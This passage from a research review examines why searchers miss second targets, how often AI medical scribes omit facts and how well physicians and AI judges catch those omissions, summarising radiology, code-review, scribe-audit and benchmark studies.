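The observed rate was 46.2%, which is 12.1 points below 58.3% but only 9.2 points below the corrected figure. So about a quarter of the apparent effect came from the method of counting, and the rest was still statistically significant. For the radiologists, the expected rate was 66.3% and the observed rate was 47.4%.

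When Becker and colleagues applied the correction to two of their own experiments, the effect was no longer significant in either. In a third experiment, published by Adamo's group, the effect shrank from 1.63 standard deviations to 0.95. Some of the smaller effects in the laboratory literature may therefore be artefacts.

The radiology experiments avoid this problem because they count every report of the original abnormality, whether it came before or after the nodule. However, they cannot show whether finding the nodule caused the misses or whether its presence alone was enough.

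### Expecting a second target

Participants had some reason to stop searching a forest scene after finding an obvious face, because only one in three such scenes also had a faint one. Participants who had found nothing had good reason to keep looking, since four in five scenes contained at least one face.

If people adjust their search to the odds, the effect should grow when second targets are rare. Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues tested this in *Probing Satisfaction of Search Using a Laboratory Analog of Medical Image Analysis* (2023) by giving each group a different proportion of two-face images, and the effect changed as they had predicted. Adamo and colleagues describe a related result from Stothart and Brockmole, who sometimes interrupted people after a first find to ask whether they expected another target. Those who more often expected one kept searching longer.

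But a general warning may not be enough. Cox, Kravitz and Mitroff (2021), in *Great expectations*, showed 84 students displays that always had one or two targets. They told one group to expect "0, 1, or 2" targets and the other "1 or 2". The students got no feedback on their answers during the main experiment.

| | Told "0, 1, or 2" | Told "1 or 2" |
|---|---|---|
| Faint targets found when alone | 70.3% | 82.6% |
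| Faint targets found on two-target displays | 64.9% | 64.9% |
| Time before giving up on a lone faint target | 9.4 s | 13.7 s |

Students who knew that every display had a target searched longer for the first one, but after finding it they stopped as soon as the other group did. The instruction affected only the search for the target it concerned, so telling a reviewer that a document certainly contains a fault might improve the search for one fault without helping with the next.

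The experiment also shows that a satisfaction-of-search score can be misleading. By one common measure, the effect was 25 points in the second group and 8 in the first. The second group's effect was larger because those students were better at finding single targets, which raised the baseline. They were no worse at finding second targets.

### Looking for more of the same

A second explanation is that finding one abnormality leads radiologists to look for others like it. A radiologist who has found a nodule may then look for round spots and overlook a fractured rib.

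The best support comes from simulated baggage screening. Adamo and colleagues describe experiments in which people searched luggage images for nearly a hundred kinds of prohibited item. They missed a second item less often when it was the same colour as the first or in the same category, as bullets and a gun are, and least often when the two were identical.

But they still missed some identical items, so similarity cannot be the whole explanation. It may also matter less to experts. In *Assessing satisfaction of search in virtual mammograms for experienced and novice searchers*, Adamo, Roque and colleagues (2023) inserted up to two artificial lesions into simulated mammograms. Students missed more second lesions when these differed from the first (a mass and a calcification, for example). Similarity made little difference to how many second lesions experienced breast-imaging readers found,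 although they, like the students, found similar ones faster. Both groups missed second lesions because of the first.

### When the first find occupies attention

A third explanation is that the first find takes up attention or memory that the reader needs for the rest of the search. *Self-Induced Attentional Blink* reports that people searching for T shapes among L shapes were more likely to miss a second target if their eyes reached it about 200 to 500 milliseconds after the first. That could explain why people sometimes look straight at a target without recognising it, but it would account for only some of the misses.

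Memory may have a longer-lasting effect. In *Memory for found targets interferes with subsequent performance in multiple-target visual search*, Cain and Mitroff (2013) changed the display as soon as someone found a target. People found more of the remaining targets if the first one disappeared or changed to a distinctive colour, but not if an ordinary distractor replaced it. If the found target had merely been a visual distraction, replacing it should have helped. Cain and Mitroff conclude that people were still holding it in memory, and that this interfered with the search.

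Removing the first target helped but did not eliminate the problem. In *A Little Bit of History Repeating* (2014), Cain, Biggs and colleagues removed the first target, showed a blank screen for half a second and then brought back the rest of the display. People found 50.4% of faint targets when they had just found another target, compared with 59.6% on single-target displays.

The researchers then showed the display again three to five trials later, after people had completed other searches. The gap was no longer significant (66.3% against 61.3%), although with 12 participants this experiment could not rule out a small effect. In further versions with a distinctive photograph behind each display, the gap was close to zero or slightly reversed. Airport security officers showed the same pattern, finding 57.4% of faint targets when they appeared alone and 60.9% after another target in one experiment,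 and 64.9% and 65.7% in a second.

These results are more convincing because Cain and colleagues counted only trials in which the obvious target came first. Becker and colleagues showed that this method tends to create an effect, yet Cain and colleagues found almost none. The delay mattered even when people knew the display was a repeat. They seem to have treated it as a new search.

Adamo and colleagues have proposed a theory that combines these explanations. They suggest that the found target becomes a mental template, which directs attention to similar things and takes up memory until it fades. This would explain why similarity, removal and time all matter, but the theory is largely untested. Several causes probably contribute, in proportions that depend on the image and the reader.

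### From images to documents and code

A missed lesion is visible in the image, so a second reader can point to a fractured rib that the first reader overlooked. A gap in a text has no location. For example, if a program never limits the number of login attempts, no line of code contains the fault, and the missing check could have gone in any of several places. A finding such as "readers looked at 90% of what they missed" therefore has no equivalent for the program.

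A closer parallel in radiology is a study Taylor describes, in which researchers removed a collarbone from chest X-rays. About 60% of radiologists failed to notice, but 83% noticed when the X-ray request gave a relevant reason, such as a search for cancer that had spread. Here too nothing was left to see, but the radiologists knew where a collarbone belongs. An "Allergies" heading in a clinical note gives the reviewer a similar place to look.

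Checking an AI system's output is most like reading an image when the reviewer searches the source for facts that the output lacks. In a consultation transcript, a patient's remark about an allergy is as visible as a lesion on a film. The reviewer can miss the remark by ending the search early, or can read it without realising that the note leaves it out.

Early stopping probably carries over most easily to this kind of review, since a reviewer who has found one serious fault may already have enough reason to send the document back. A lapse in attention lasting a fraction of a second seems less relevant to someone reading a report for twenty minutes. The delayed-repeat experiments suggest that it may help to correct the first fault, work on something else and then review the document afresh. But those experiments used T shapes, so this idea still needs testing on documents.

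Code review provides some direct evidence. In *Primers or Reminders?* (2020), Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli asked 85 developers to review a code change. Some could see an earlier reviewer's comment about a bug. When the comment was about a type of bug that reviewers do not usually consider, developers who saw it were more likely to find another bug of that type. They were no less likely to find bugs of other types.

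An existing comment helped developers find similar bugs and did no detectable harm elsewhere, which is encouraging for teams whose reviewers see one another's comments. The result is weaker evidence about satisfaction of search, because the developers were shown the first bug instead of finding it themselves, and the study was about bugs in general rather than missing content.

The 1990 radiology experiment would adapt well to this question. Researchers could take a clinical note that lacks one important fact and make a second version that also contains an obvious false statement. Each reviewer would see one version with the transcript, and the researchers would score only whether the reviewer reported the missing fact. They would also need complete notes, with and without the same false statement, to tell whether finding it made reviewers worse at recognising omissions or only more reluctant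 to report them.

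## How often AI systems leave things out, and how often people notice

The best counts of omissions in AI output come from audits of scribes, in which researchers give a scribe a known consultation and compare its note with what the doctor and patient said. Omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors in three audits that relied on human readers, but only 23.1% in the census of three commercial scribes by Fox and colleagues. Much of this gap seems to come from how each team looked for errors.

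### Why the counts differ

In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) turned recordings of 11 real outpatient visits into scripts. A researcher read the patient's lines and a medical resident read the physician's, while one of two commercial AI scribes drafted a note. The residents then checked the 44 draft notes and found 127 errors, or 2.9 per note. Omissions accounted for 55 of one product's 66 errors and 33 of the other's 61. One note, for example, described an ear examination but left out which ear.

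The residents had just read the consultation aloud, so they probably noticed missing facts more easily than a clinician signing notes hours later would. They may still have overlooked some omissions, which the audit could not count.

*Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* (Kernberg, Gold and Mohan, 2024) used a checklist, so its error count depended less on raters noticing what was missing. Two clinical experts first listed what a note on each of 14 simulated consultations should report. The researchers then gave ChatGPT-4 each transcript three times with a one-line request for a note, and two raters checked the notes against the list. They found an average of 23.6 errors per case, of which 86.3% were omissions. In a pneumonia case, ChatGPT-4 left out the recommendation to admit the patient to hospital. The study tested a general chatbot with a minimal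 prompt, so these figures may not apply to commercial AI scribes.

Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, played the same 14 consultations to five scribe platforms and scored the notes against the same lists of items. They found about 16 errors per case, 76.3% of them omissions. The best platform left out 13% of the listed items and the worst, a free one, left out 34%. Two platforms dropped a pregnant patient's aspirin allergy. Nine of the 13 errors with the potential for severe harm or death involved omissions.

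These two audits share their cases and lists, so they are not independent evidence that omissions dominate. They do suggest that using a list changes the error count. Anderson and colleagues found more than five times as many errors per note as Biro and colleagues. The products and consultations differed, but a reader without a list will probably overlook many errors. A list also increases the proportion of recorded errors that are omissions, because it prompts raters to check for each item, whereas they have to spot invented details unaided.

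Fox and colleagues used AI models instead of human readers. One model searched every note twelve times, eleven times for a particular kind of failure and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each of these, and a third settled disagreements. Of the 618 findings that survived, 143 were omissions. Several searches could report the same error, so the team's main estimate is roughly 265 distinct errors.

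| Audit | Notes | How the team found errors | Omissions as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | 44, from two scribes | Residents read the notes after performing the scripts | 83% and 54% |
| Kernberg and colleagues | 42, from ChatGPT-4 | Raters used a list of expected content | 86.3% |
| Anderson and colleagues | 70, from five scribes | Raters used the same list | 76.3% |
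| Fox and colleagues | 565, from three scribes | AI models proposed errors, then tried to refute them | 23.1% |

About 24.6% of the proposed fabrications survived the refutation stage, compared with 6.1% of the 1,284 errors from the search for omissions. A model confirming a fabrication only has to establish that the transcript does not support the statement. Confirming an omission also requires deciding that the note should have contained the missing fact, and the model's instructions were to reject anything it could defensibly reject.

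If the proposed omissions had survived at the same rate as the fabrications, about 316 would have remained instead of 78. Omissions would then have made up about 45% of all findings, closing most of the gap with the lowest figure from the human audits.

Fox and colleagues had one of the two refuting models reread 40 of the rejected omissions and classify why each was rejected, so the model was partly checking its own verdicts. The panel had rejected 26 because the fact was not important enough or did not belong in that kind of note, and ten because it found the fact elsewhere in the note. A physician reviewed ten of the 40 and agreed with the rejection in all eight they could judge. The strict count therefore mostly reflects a narrower standard for what a note must contain, though the physician's sample was too small to rule out wrongly rejected omissions.

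The results look more alike when researchers count notes instead of errors. In the census, 15.4% of notes had at least one confirmed omission. Fox and colleagues compare this with a 2026 scribe pilot by Taylor and colleagues, in which physicians assessed 356 of their own AI-drafted notes and reported accidental omissions in 18%. Both figures are more likely to be too low than too high, because the physicians probably missed some omissions and the census was strict by design.

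### Which facts go missing

Other comparisons of scribes also found omissions. Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, tested seven products on eight recorded consultations, and omissions were the dominant error. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (2025) reports at least one omission for each of six products. The scribe with video is an exception, since most of its mistakes were incorrect statements rather than omissions. Fox and colleagues found that adding video removed almost all of the omissions that occurred with sound alone, presumably because a camera can capture a medicine label that nobody reads aloud.

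Some omissions come from a product's design. In the census, one scribe repeatedly left out the diagnosis the clinician had given the patient. After a clinician suggested gastroenteritis, for example, the note contained the resulting advice but no diagnosis. All 53 findings in this group came from that scribe, and both of its note templates produced them. A clinic could learn to check for a fault like this.

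Many omissions are less predictable. When Kernberg and colleagues ran the same transcript through ChatGPT-4 three times, it reported 53% of the listed items correctly every time and nearly 30% only once or twice. Across the five platforms that Anderson and colleagues tested, only 4.3% of items were missing or wrong in every note. A clinician therefore cannot rely on experience to predict which fact will be missing next time. But comparing two drafts might reveal many omissions, since one draft often contains what another lacks. Neither audit tested this as a way of reviewing notes.

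Clinicians leave things out of their own notes too. *An intelligent listening framework for capturing encounter notes from a doctor-patient dialog* describes a 1975 study that compared 51 taped consultations at a children's clinic with the written records. The records lacked 12% of the allergies, 31% of the reasons for follow-up and 51% of the causes of illness mentioned aloud. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (2025), clinicians rated AI summaries of simulated patient records above summaries by other clinicians in 25 of 70 cases. They praised those AI summaries partly for not omitting important information.

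So an AI scribe may not leave out more than the clinician it replaces, though the census had no clinician-written notes for comparison. But the clinician's task changes from deciding what to put in the note to noticing what the scribe left out before signing it.

### Four flawed drafts among eighteen

Biro and colleagues and Anderson and colleagues both argue that omissions are harder to catch than stated errors, because a reader can recognise a stated error in the text but has to recall an omitted fact from the consultation. Neither group tested this claim in its audit. The nearest test with physicians is another 2025 study by Biro's group, *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, and its results do not clearly support the claim.

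The researchers recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area. Each physician reviewed AI-generated draft replies to 18 messages from fictitious patients and could edit each draft before sending it. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors planted in four of the drafts. Two contained stated errors, a misspelled medicine name and outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination. The other two failed to recognise an emergency. One overlooked signs of a possible blood clot, and the other gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

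On average, physicians missed two thirds of the flawed AI drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error (13 to 15, according to epocrates), and only one corrected all four.

Between 35% and 45% of physicians sent each flawed draft unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least 20% must have edited the draft and still left the error in. An edit is therefore poor evidence that the reviewer has checked the whole message. Yet afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% considered the drafts safe to use.

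Fox and colleagues report that the physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. They conclude that people may not share the AI judges' particular weakness with omissions, though they call the comparison "indicative only".

Five physicians caught the missed ketoacidosis. Given the overall average, about seven must have caught each of the other three errors. That makes about 12 catches in 40 opportunities (30%) for the omissions and 14 in 40 (35%) for the stated errors. With so few opportunities, the data are also compatible with physicians catching stated errors 20 percentage points more often than omissions. The study also used only two errors of each type, so the result could depend heavily on which ones the researchers chose. A different pair of stated errors, such as a tenfold overdose and a wrong patient's name, might have been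 much easier to catch.

The two omissions were also unusual in leaving the physician something to question, which deleting an allergy from a clinical note does not do. The reply about the sick child didn't say to seek urgent care, but it did give advice about a stomach virus, and a physician who questioned that explanation could find the omission.

The physicians also had the patient's message to work from, so they did not need to remember a consultation. They mainly needed medical judgement to recognise that the symptoms were urgent and that the draft should have advised the patient accordingly. In the experiments on added and deleted details, people did worst with deletions when they had to remember the original, and some studies with pictures found no disadvantage for deletions at all. The message study fits that pattern, which makes it hard to defend a general claim that people find stated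 errors more easily than omissions. They may still do so when they have to rely on their memory of the source.

### What clinicians find in everyday use

Reports from practice include only the problems that clinicians notice. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (2026), ten physicians left 147 comments on AI summaries of patients' records. When they reported an inaccuracy, they mentioned missing or confusing information more often than hallucinations, which are details the AI invented.

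These comments don't show that people are good at spotting omissions, because nobody can work out a detection rate from them without knowing how many errors of each type the summaries contained. Suppose the summaries contained 100 omissions and 10 hallucinations, and the physicians noticed 30 omissions and 8 hallucinations. They would report omissions almost four times as often as hallucinations, even though they detected 30% of the omissions and 80% of the hallucinations.

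*Ambient AI in primary care* (2026), a survey of general practitioners in the UK, has the same limitation. Of the 141 who used AI scribes, 44% found errors in 10–30% of the documentation. Some 41% of users corrected nearly every note, while 16% corrected a tenth of them or fewer. About half considered the errors insignificant or minor. The survey cannot distinguish a doctor whose scribe makes few errors from one who reads its notes too quickly to find them.

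Anderson and colleagues cite research on notes produced by speech recognition, in which between 4.8% and 71% of notes still contained errors after a clinician signed them. The range is probably so wide as much because standards differed as because care did. It also combines omissions with incorrect statements, so it does not show which kind of error more often remains after signing.

### When the computer marks nothing

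Reviewers increasingly have software that flags possible problems, and they may stop looking for anything it does not flag. Automation researchers call a person's failure to act because a machine gave no alert an "omission error". This term describes the person's behaviour, whereas "omission" has so far meant missing content in this report. If a checking tool fails to flag a missing allergy and the clinician signs the note as a result, the missing allergy is the omission and signing the note is the "omission error". Omission errors and acting on false alerts are both forms of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself.

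Some of the best evidence comes from breast screening. Computer-aided detection software marks features of a mammogram that might be cancer. These marks, called prompts, are meant to draw attention to something the reader could overlook. Readers are not supposed to assume that an area without a prompt is healthy.

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output*, tested how readers respond when the software is wrong. Twenty readers examined 60 sets of mammograms, each with the computer's output, and decided whether to recall each patient for further tests. Half of the sets contained cancer, and the researchers chose them so that the output was incorrect for half of those cancers, far more than usual.

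The results were unexpected, so the team asked 19 other readers to examine the same cases without the computer's output. On average, these readers detected significantly more cancers than the original readers had. The difference was largest for cancers that the computer had not marked correctly.

Both groups saw the same cancers, so the comparison accounts for the possibility that unprompted cancers are harder to see. The groups were made up of different people, who may have differed in skill. But a general difference in skill should also have affected correctly prompted cancers, and would not easily explain why the gap was widest where the computer had failed.

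*Automation Bias in Medical Decision Making* (2005), by the same team, describes cases in which the software missed the cancer and placed its prompts elsewhere on the mammogram. A misplaced prompt may do harm by giving the reader somewhere else to look. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (2023) suggests that people search the prompted area first and other areas less. This resembles satisfaction of search, except that the computer makes the first find. In one of the paper's experiments, people were also more likely to mistake a cancer for a benign mass when a prompt was wrong. Prompts may therefore affect judgement as well as search, though the effect on judgement appeared in only some of the laboratory's experiments.

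*Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* (2008), which covered 315 cancer cases and 861 normal ones, also found that readers were more likely to recall patients whose mammograms had prompts. The prompts did not necessarily cause these recalls, because the software marks areas that look suspicious, and many of those would have worried a reader anyway. The experiment by Alberdi and colleagues is more informative about the prompts' effect because one group read the same films without them.

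Prompts can also help readers find more cancers. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003) had 19 radiologists read 120 cases both with and without the software. The cases included 31 cancers that were found after readers had passed a screening mammogram as normal.

| | Without prompts | With prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers recalled | 32.2% | 42.1% |
| Cases without cancer recalled | 16.9% | 23.9% |

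With prompts, the radiologists found more cancers but also recalled more healthy patients, as would happen if the prompts had merely made them readier to recall people. A standard measure called d′ uses both rates to estimate how well readers distinguish cancer from normal tissue, with 0 meaning not at all. It was 0.50 without prompts and 0.51 with them, which gives little sign that the prompts helped readers tell the two apart. This calculation pools all the readers and assumes that their confidence varies equally for both kinds of case.

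This result can be reconciled with the one from Alberdi and colleagues. The software missed 15 of the 31 cancers, so its failures were about as common in both studies and cannot explain why detection rose in one and fell in the other. Differences in the readers, the cases or how the readers used the prompts might explain it. Overall detection can also rise while detection of unprompted cancers falls, if the gain on prompted cancers is larger. Researchers have to report the two groups of cancers separately to show this harm.

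The same distinction matters for software that checks clinical notes. Suppose a clinic's checking tool detects 25% of omissions, and its clinicians detect 30% without it. If the clinicians keep reading as carefully as before, and which omissions they detect is unrelated to which ones the tool detects, the two together should detect about 48%. But if the clinicians check only the notes that the tool flags, the combined rate cannot exceed 25%, which is lower than the 30% they detect without the tool.

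Nobody has measured where real clinicians fall between those extremes. The AI judges that Fox and colleagues tested barely distinguished notes with omissions from complete ones, so a clinician can conclude very little when such a judge doesn't flag a note. A clinic could label unflagged notes "not checked for missing information" instead of showing a green tick. The 2023 mammography study offers some support for this, since it mainly found that drawing attention to the fact that the software can be wrong helped people detect cancers.

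## How often AI judges catch omissions

An AI judge can catch an omission only if its underlying language model detects missing content. In the simplest test of this ability, a model receives a complete text and a copy with parts removed, and must name the missing parts.

### Finding a deleted line

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) ran this test on 14 language models with 4,302 pairs of texts. The texts were poems of 100 to 1,000 lines, sequences of numbers, and proposed code changes from GitHub. The researchers deleted about a tenth of the lines or numbers, and in the code they deleted only lines that were part of the change. For the poems, the prompt described a student who had recited the poem from memory and wanted to know which lines were missing.

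The answers were scored by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If a poem has 100 lines and 10 are missing, a model that lists all 100 as missing has perfect recall, but its F1 is only 18% because 90 of its answers are wrong.

| Model | Poems | Number sequences | Code changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3% | 95.4% | 30.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7% | 96.0% | 40.0% |
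| GPT-4.1 | 54.3% | 57.5% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 38.4% | 48.1% | 39.4% |

The first two models had the best averages, and the highest score on code was 40.0%. Fu and colleagues point out that a simple program could solve all of these tasks by comparing the two versions.

The models did much better at finding additions. When the researchers inserted lines from a Harry Potter dataset instead of deleting lines, the three models they tested scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code. But a sentence about Harry Potter stands out in code, so this comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Text Uncanny Valley*, made the comparison fairer by inserting invented code into code and invented clauses into contracts. They tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku, and all three still found nearly every line added to code but scored much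 lower on deleted lines.

Fu and colleagues suspect the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws information from other parts of its input. A model can attend to an inserted line, but a deleted line leaves nothing in the copy to attend to. To test this, they put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, and its score on code rose from 35.7% to 64.9%. Across the three models tested, the marker raised average scores by 41.9% in relative terms. A row of underscores also helped, but less.

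This fits the attention explanation but does not prove it, because the markers also show the model how many gaps there are and where. The model then only has to look up what the original has at each one. A reviewer could not use this remedy, because placing a marker requires knowing where the gap is.

Attention is also unlikely to fully explain the poor scores on code. Tong and colleagues found that all three of their models got better at spotting deleted code when they inserted a space after the first character of each unbroken run of characters. The spaces didn't mark the deletions, but they broke up long names such as "getUserByEmailAndPassword". The models may therefore have had trouble with matching long names between the two versions as well as with gaps.

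The 2025 scores are now mostly out of date. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), which proposes a standard format for describing AI benchmarks, reports a rerun with Claude 4 Sonnet, a slightly later model. The model scored about 98.6% on poems and 100% on number sequences, so those tasks are no longer very informative. On code it scored 23.4% with one prompt and 44.7% with another, which suggests that the result depends partly on how the model understood the task. The website for AbsenceBench, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still listed only the original 14 models in June 2026, so it is no guide to the models of late 2026. An agent that can run a comparison program should not find the task difficult.

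### Building notes with one known gap

A program that compares two texts line by line can't check a clinical note against a consultation, because the note states the same facts in different words. To measure how well AI judges make this check, Fox and colleagues, who work for a company that sells AI evaluation, needed notes that each lacked one known fact.

The 98 clinician-written reference notes described earlier could not serve as the complete versions, because they averaged 10.7 material discrepancies per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. In one consultation, for example, the clinician said "i think you've got a little contusion", but the note recorded a definite diagnosis. If researchers deleted one fact from a note that already lacked several and treated the original as complete, they would count a false alarm when a judge correctly flagged the original's omissions.

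Fox and colleagues therefore built their answer key from the transcripts. A language model read each transcript, without seeing any note, and listed the facts a good note should contain, with a supporting quotation for each. Three further model checks tested whether the transcript supported the list, whether the facts mattered clinically, and whether anything had come from outside the transcript. A list with serious problems got one revision, and the team generally discarded it if the problems remained. They also tried the method on 30 consultations they had written themselves, for which they already had lists of facts. The 27 new lists that passed the checks contained 646 of the 650 facts on the original lists.

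The team used each list to correct and complete the clinician's note, then made copies that each lacked one fact. Removing a fact completely was difficult because notes repeat facts. Models from two families checked the results and accepted only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact. Most of the others failed because the fact was still in the note or the note no longer read naturally.

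The final test had 293 notes with an omission, 202 with an added or altered statement, and 112 complete notes. Of the notes with an omission, 150 contained nothing of the omitted fact, 86 contained a fragment of it, and 57 still contained the fact elsewhere.

Models did most of this construction and checking. "Complete" means complete relative to the list, and 17 of the 98 corrected notes still failed the strictest check. No independent clinician has confirmed that the omissions are failures of documentation, but the stated errors have partial outside support. On a separate set of clinical texts with errors labelled by physicians, the best of the team's eight judge designs had an ROC area of 0.811, compared with 0.575 on the omissions.

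### Eight designs of judge

All eight designs used the same GPT-family model and asked whether the transcript supported everything in the note. Four also asked whether anything important was missing. Half gave a yes-or-no verdict, and half gave a score from 0 to 10. Half ran once per note, and half ran eight times and combined the answers. Fox and colleagues fixed the rule for flagging a note before the test.

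| Judge checks for | Answer | Times asked | Paired discrimination, stated errors | Paired discrimination, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only | yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support only | yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support only | score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support only | score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
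| Support and completeness | yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness | yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness | score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Support and completeness | score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

The support-only judges weren't told to look for omissions, so their results near 0.5 are unsurprising. The results from the four judges that were told to look for them are more informative. These judges' paired discrimination was 0.79 to 0.94 for stated errors, but only 0.54 to 0.63 for omissions.

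On single notes, the completeness judge that gave one score flagged 58.7% of those with a stated error but only 4.7% of those with an omission, slightly less than its false-alarm rate of 5.7%.

Some omitted facts were still stated elsewhere in the note, but this does not fully explain the weak results. The best design scored 0.526, close to chance, on those omissions and 0.690 when the fact was missing entirely. Even complete omissions were much harder to catch than stated errors. Scores rose modestly with the fact's importance, from 0.568 for peripheral facts to 0.683 for critical ones.

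The two yes-or-no completeness designs seem somewhat able to tell flawed notes from complete ones, but their rates count each note three times, once per run. When Fox and colleagues reduced the runs to one majority verdict per note, the gap between detections and false alarms was only 1.2 to 1.7 standard errors, which could easily be chance. A different threshold would not have made any design effective, since all eight ROC areas for omissions were between 0.503 and 0.575.

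The researchers built the stated errors in an earlier round than most of the omissions, so differences in how they built the two could account for some of the gap. But when they kept only the newer omissions, the gap for the best design widened slightly, from 0.305 to 0.329.

### Five attempts to improve the judge

The table already covers three possible remedies, which are a wider instruction, a score instead of a verdict, and repeated votes.

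Telling the judge to check completeness made it flag more notes, both flawed and correct. When the judge gave a single yes-or-no answer, detection rose from 9.6% to 40.3%, but false alarms rose from 8.9% to 31.8%. Fox and colleagues saw the same change when they added the instruction for a judge reading the physician-labelled texts, where it could not have helped because the texts contained stated errors but no omissions. The judge then flagged 96.8% of the flawed texts, up from 87.8%, and 72.9% of the correct ones, up from 52.8%. The ROC area barely changed, from 0.800 to 0.811, so looking only at detection would have given the false impression that the judge had improved.

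Asking the completeness judge for one score instead of one verdict had the opposite effect to the wider instruction. Detection fell from 40.3% to 4.7%, and false alarms fell from 31.8% to 5.7%. Paired discrimination rose slightly, from 0.539 to 0.585, but the judge still could not tell which individual notes had omissions.

Asking a judge eight times mainly broke ties. For the completeness judge that gave scores, the share of pairs in which the flawed note scored lower rose from 27% to 43%, but many of those pairs had previously been tied. The share in which the flawed note scored higher also rose, from about 10% to 16%. Counting each tie as half correct, the share ordered correctly rose from 58.5% to 63.4%.

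The fourth remedy was to reword the prompt. The company's own production judge, built to find false statements, had an instruction not to count omissions as errors. Deleting this instruction lowered detection from 16.4% to 13.1%. Adding an instruction to report clinically significant omissions raised detection to 25.6%. All three versions flagged 12.1% of complete notes, so the added instruction was an exception to the pattern in improving detection with no measured increase in false alarms. The gain was still small. Paired discrimination for omissions reached only 0.556, and the false-alarm rate was above the 10% that Fox and colleagues consider usable.

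A prompt the team wrote specifically for omissions, with eight worked examples, also did better than chance, flagging 8.4% of notes with an omission and 2.7% of complete ones. Its flags were worth following up, but it missed about 11 of every 12 notes with an omission.

The last remedy used a program called GEPA to rewrite the judge's prompt. GEPA has a language model read a record of the judge's mistakes and propose a new prompt, and GEPA keeps that prompt if the judge then scores better. In the main experiment, GEPA learned from 45 consultations and used another 20 to decide which prompts to keep. The researchers set aside 47 more for a final test.

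The prompt that GEPA produced for the best of the eight designs raised paired discrimination by only 0.004 on those 47 consultations. It flagged 11 of 131 notes with omissions, while the original prompt flagged 17, and both had a false-alarm rate of 6.4%. An earlier search had seemed more promising during development, when its winning prompt flagged 2 of 22 complete notes. On the full test, that prompt flagged 21.9% of complete notes and 23.0% of those with an omission.

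That earlier prompt told the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. The judge had no room to do this because the researchers had turned off its reasoning and limited its answer to 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words).

### Another model, and time to reason

All the results in the table come from that restricted setting, which Fox and colleagues chose to match the cost and speed of checks in commercial products. A stronger model, or one with time to reason, may do better.

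The team reran two of the designs with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its best results came from the completeness judge that gave one score:

| | GPT-family judge | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Paired discrimination, stated errors | 0.895 | 0.961 |
| Paired discrimination, omissions | 0.585 | 0.683 |
| Notes with a stated error flagged | 58.7% | 90.9% |
| Notes with an omission flagged | 4.7% | 19.9% |
| Complete notes flagged | 5.7% | 2.1% |

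Gemini detected omissions clearly more often than it raised false alarms in all three runs, so the finding that judges can't detect omissions in single notes does not apply to every model. Gemini still missed four out of five omissions, and it found incorrect statements far more easily.

Gemini would have caught considerably more omissions if every note it scored below 10 had counted as flagged. Its detection rate would have been 44.9%, with 9.6% false alarms. That false-alarm rate is just within the team's limit, and the detection rate is much higher than any of the eight original designs achieved within that limit. But the researchers found this threshold after seeing the scores, and it works only because Gemini gave most complete notes a perfect 10. Someone would need to test it on new notes before relying on it.

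Gemini's advantage may come partly from reasoning. Google's service does not let users turn reasoning off completely, so Gemini ran at the minimal setting, while the GPT-family judge ran without reasoning.

Fox and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning separately by increasing the GPT-family judge's reasoning while keeping the prompt the same. They used the 47 consultations they had set aside, which contained 131 omissions. Paired discrimination for the single-score completeness judge rose from 0.570 without reasoning to 0.641 with medium reasoning and 0.670 with high reasoning.

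The benefit of reasoning depended on the prompt. With the hand-written prompt and its worked examples, the score rose by only 0.013, which is within chance variation. With the prompt from GEPA's earlier search, it rose from 0.546 to 0.669. Using that prompt and giving the judge room to follow its instructions became one of the two methods Fox and colleagues recommend. Reasoning did not help any of the judges find an omission when the note still stated the fact elsewhere.

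A high reasoning budget made the ordinary completeness judge better at ranking a flawed note below its complete version. The researchers did not test whether it also gave that judge a usable rule for single notes, which a clinic that can afford the extra reasoning would want to know.

### Notes from real scribes

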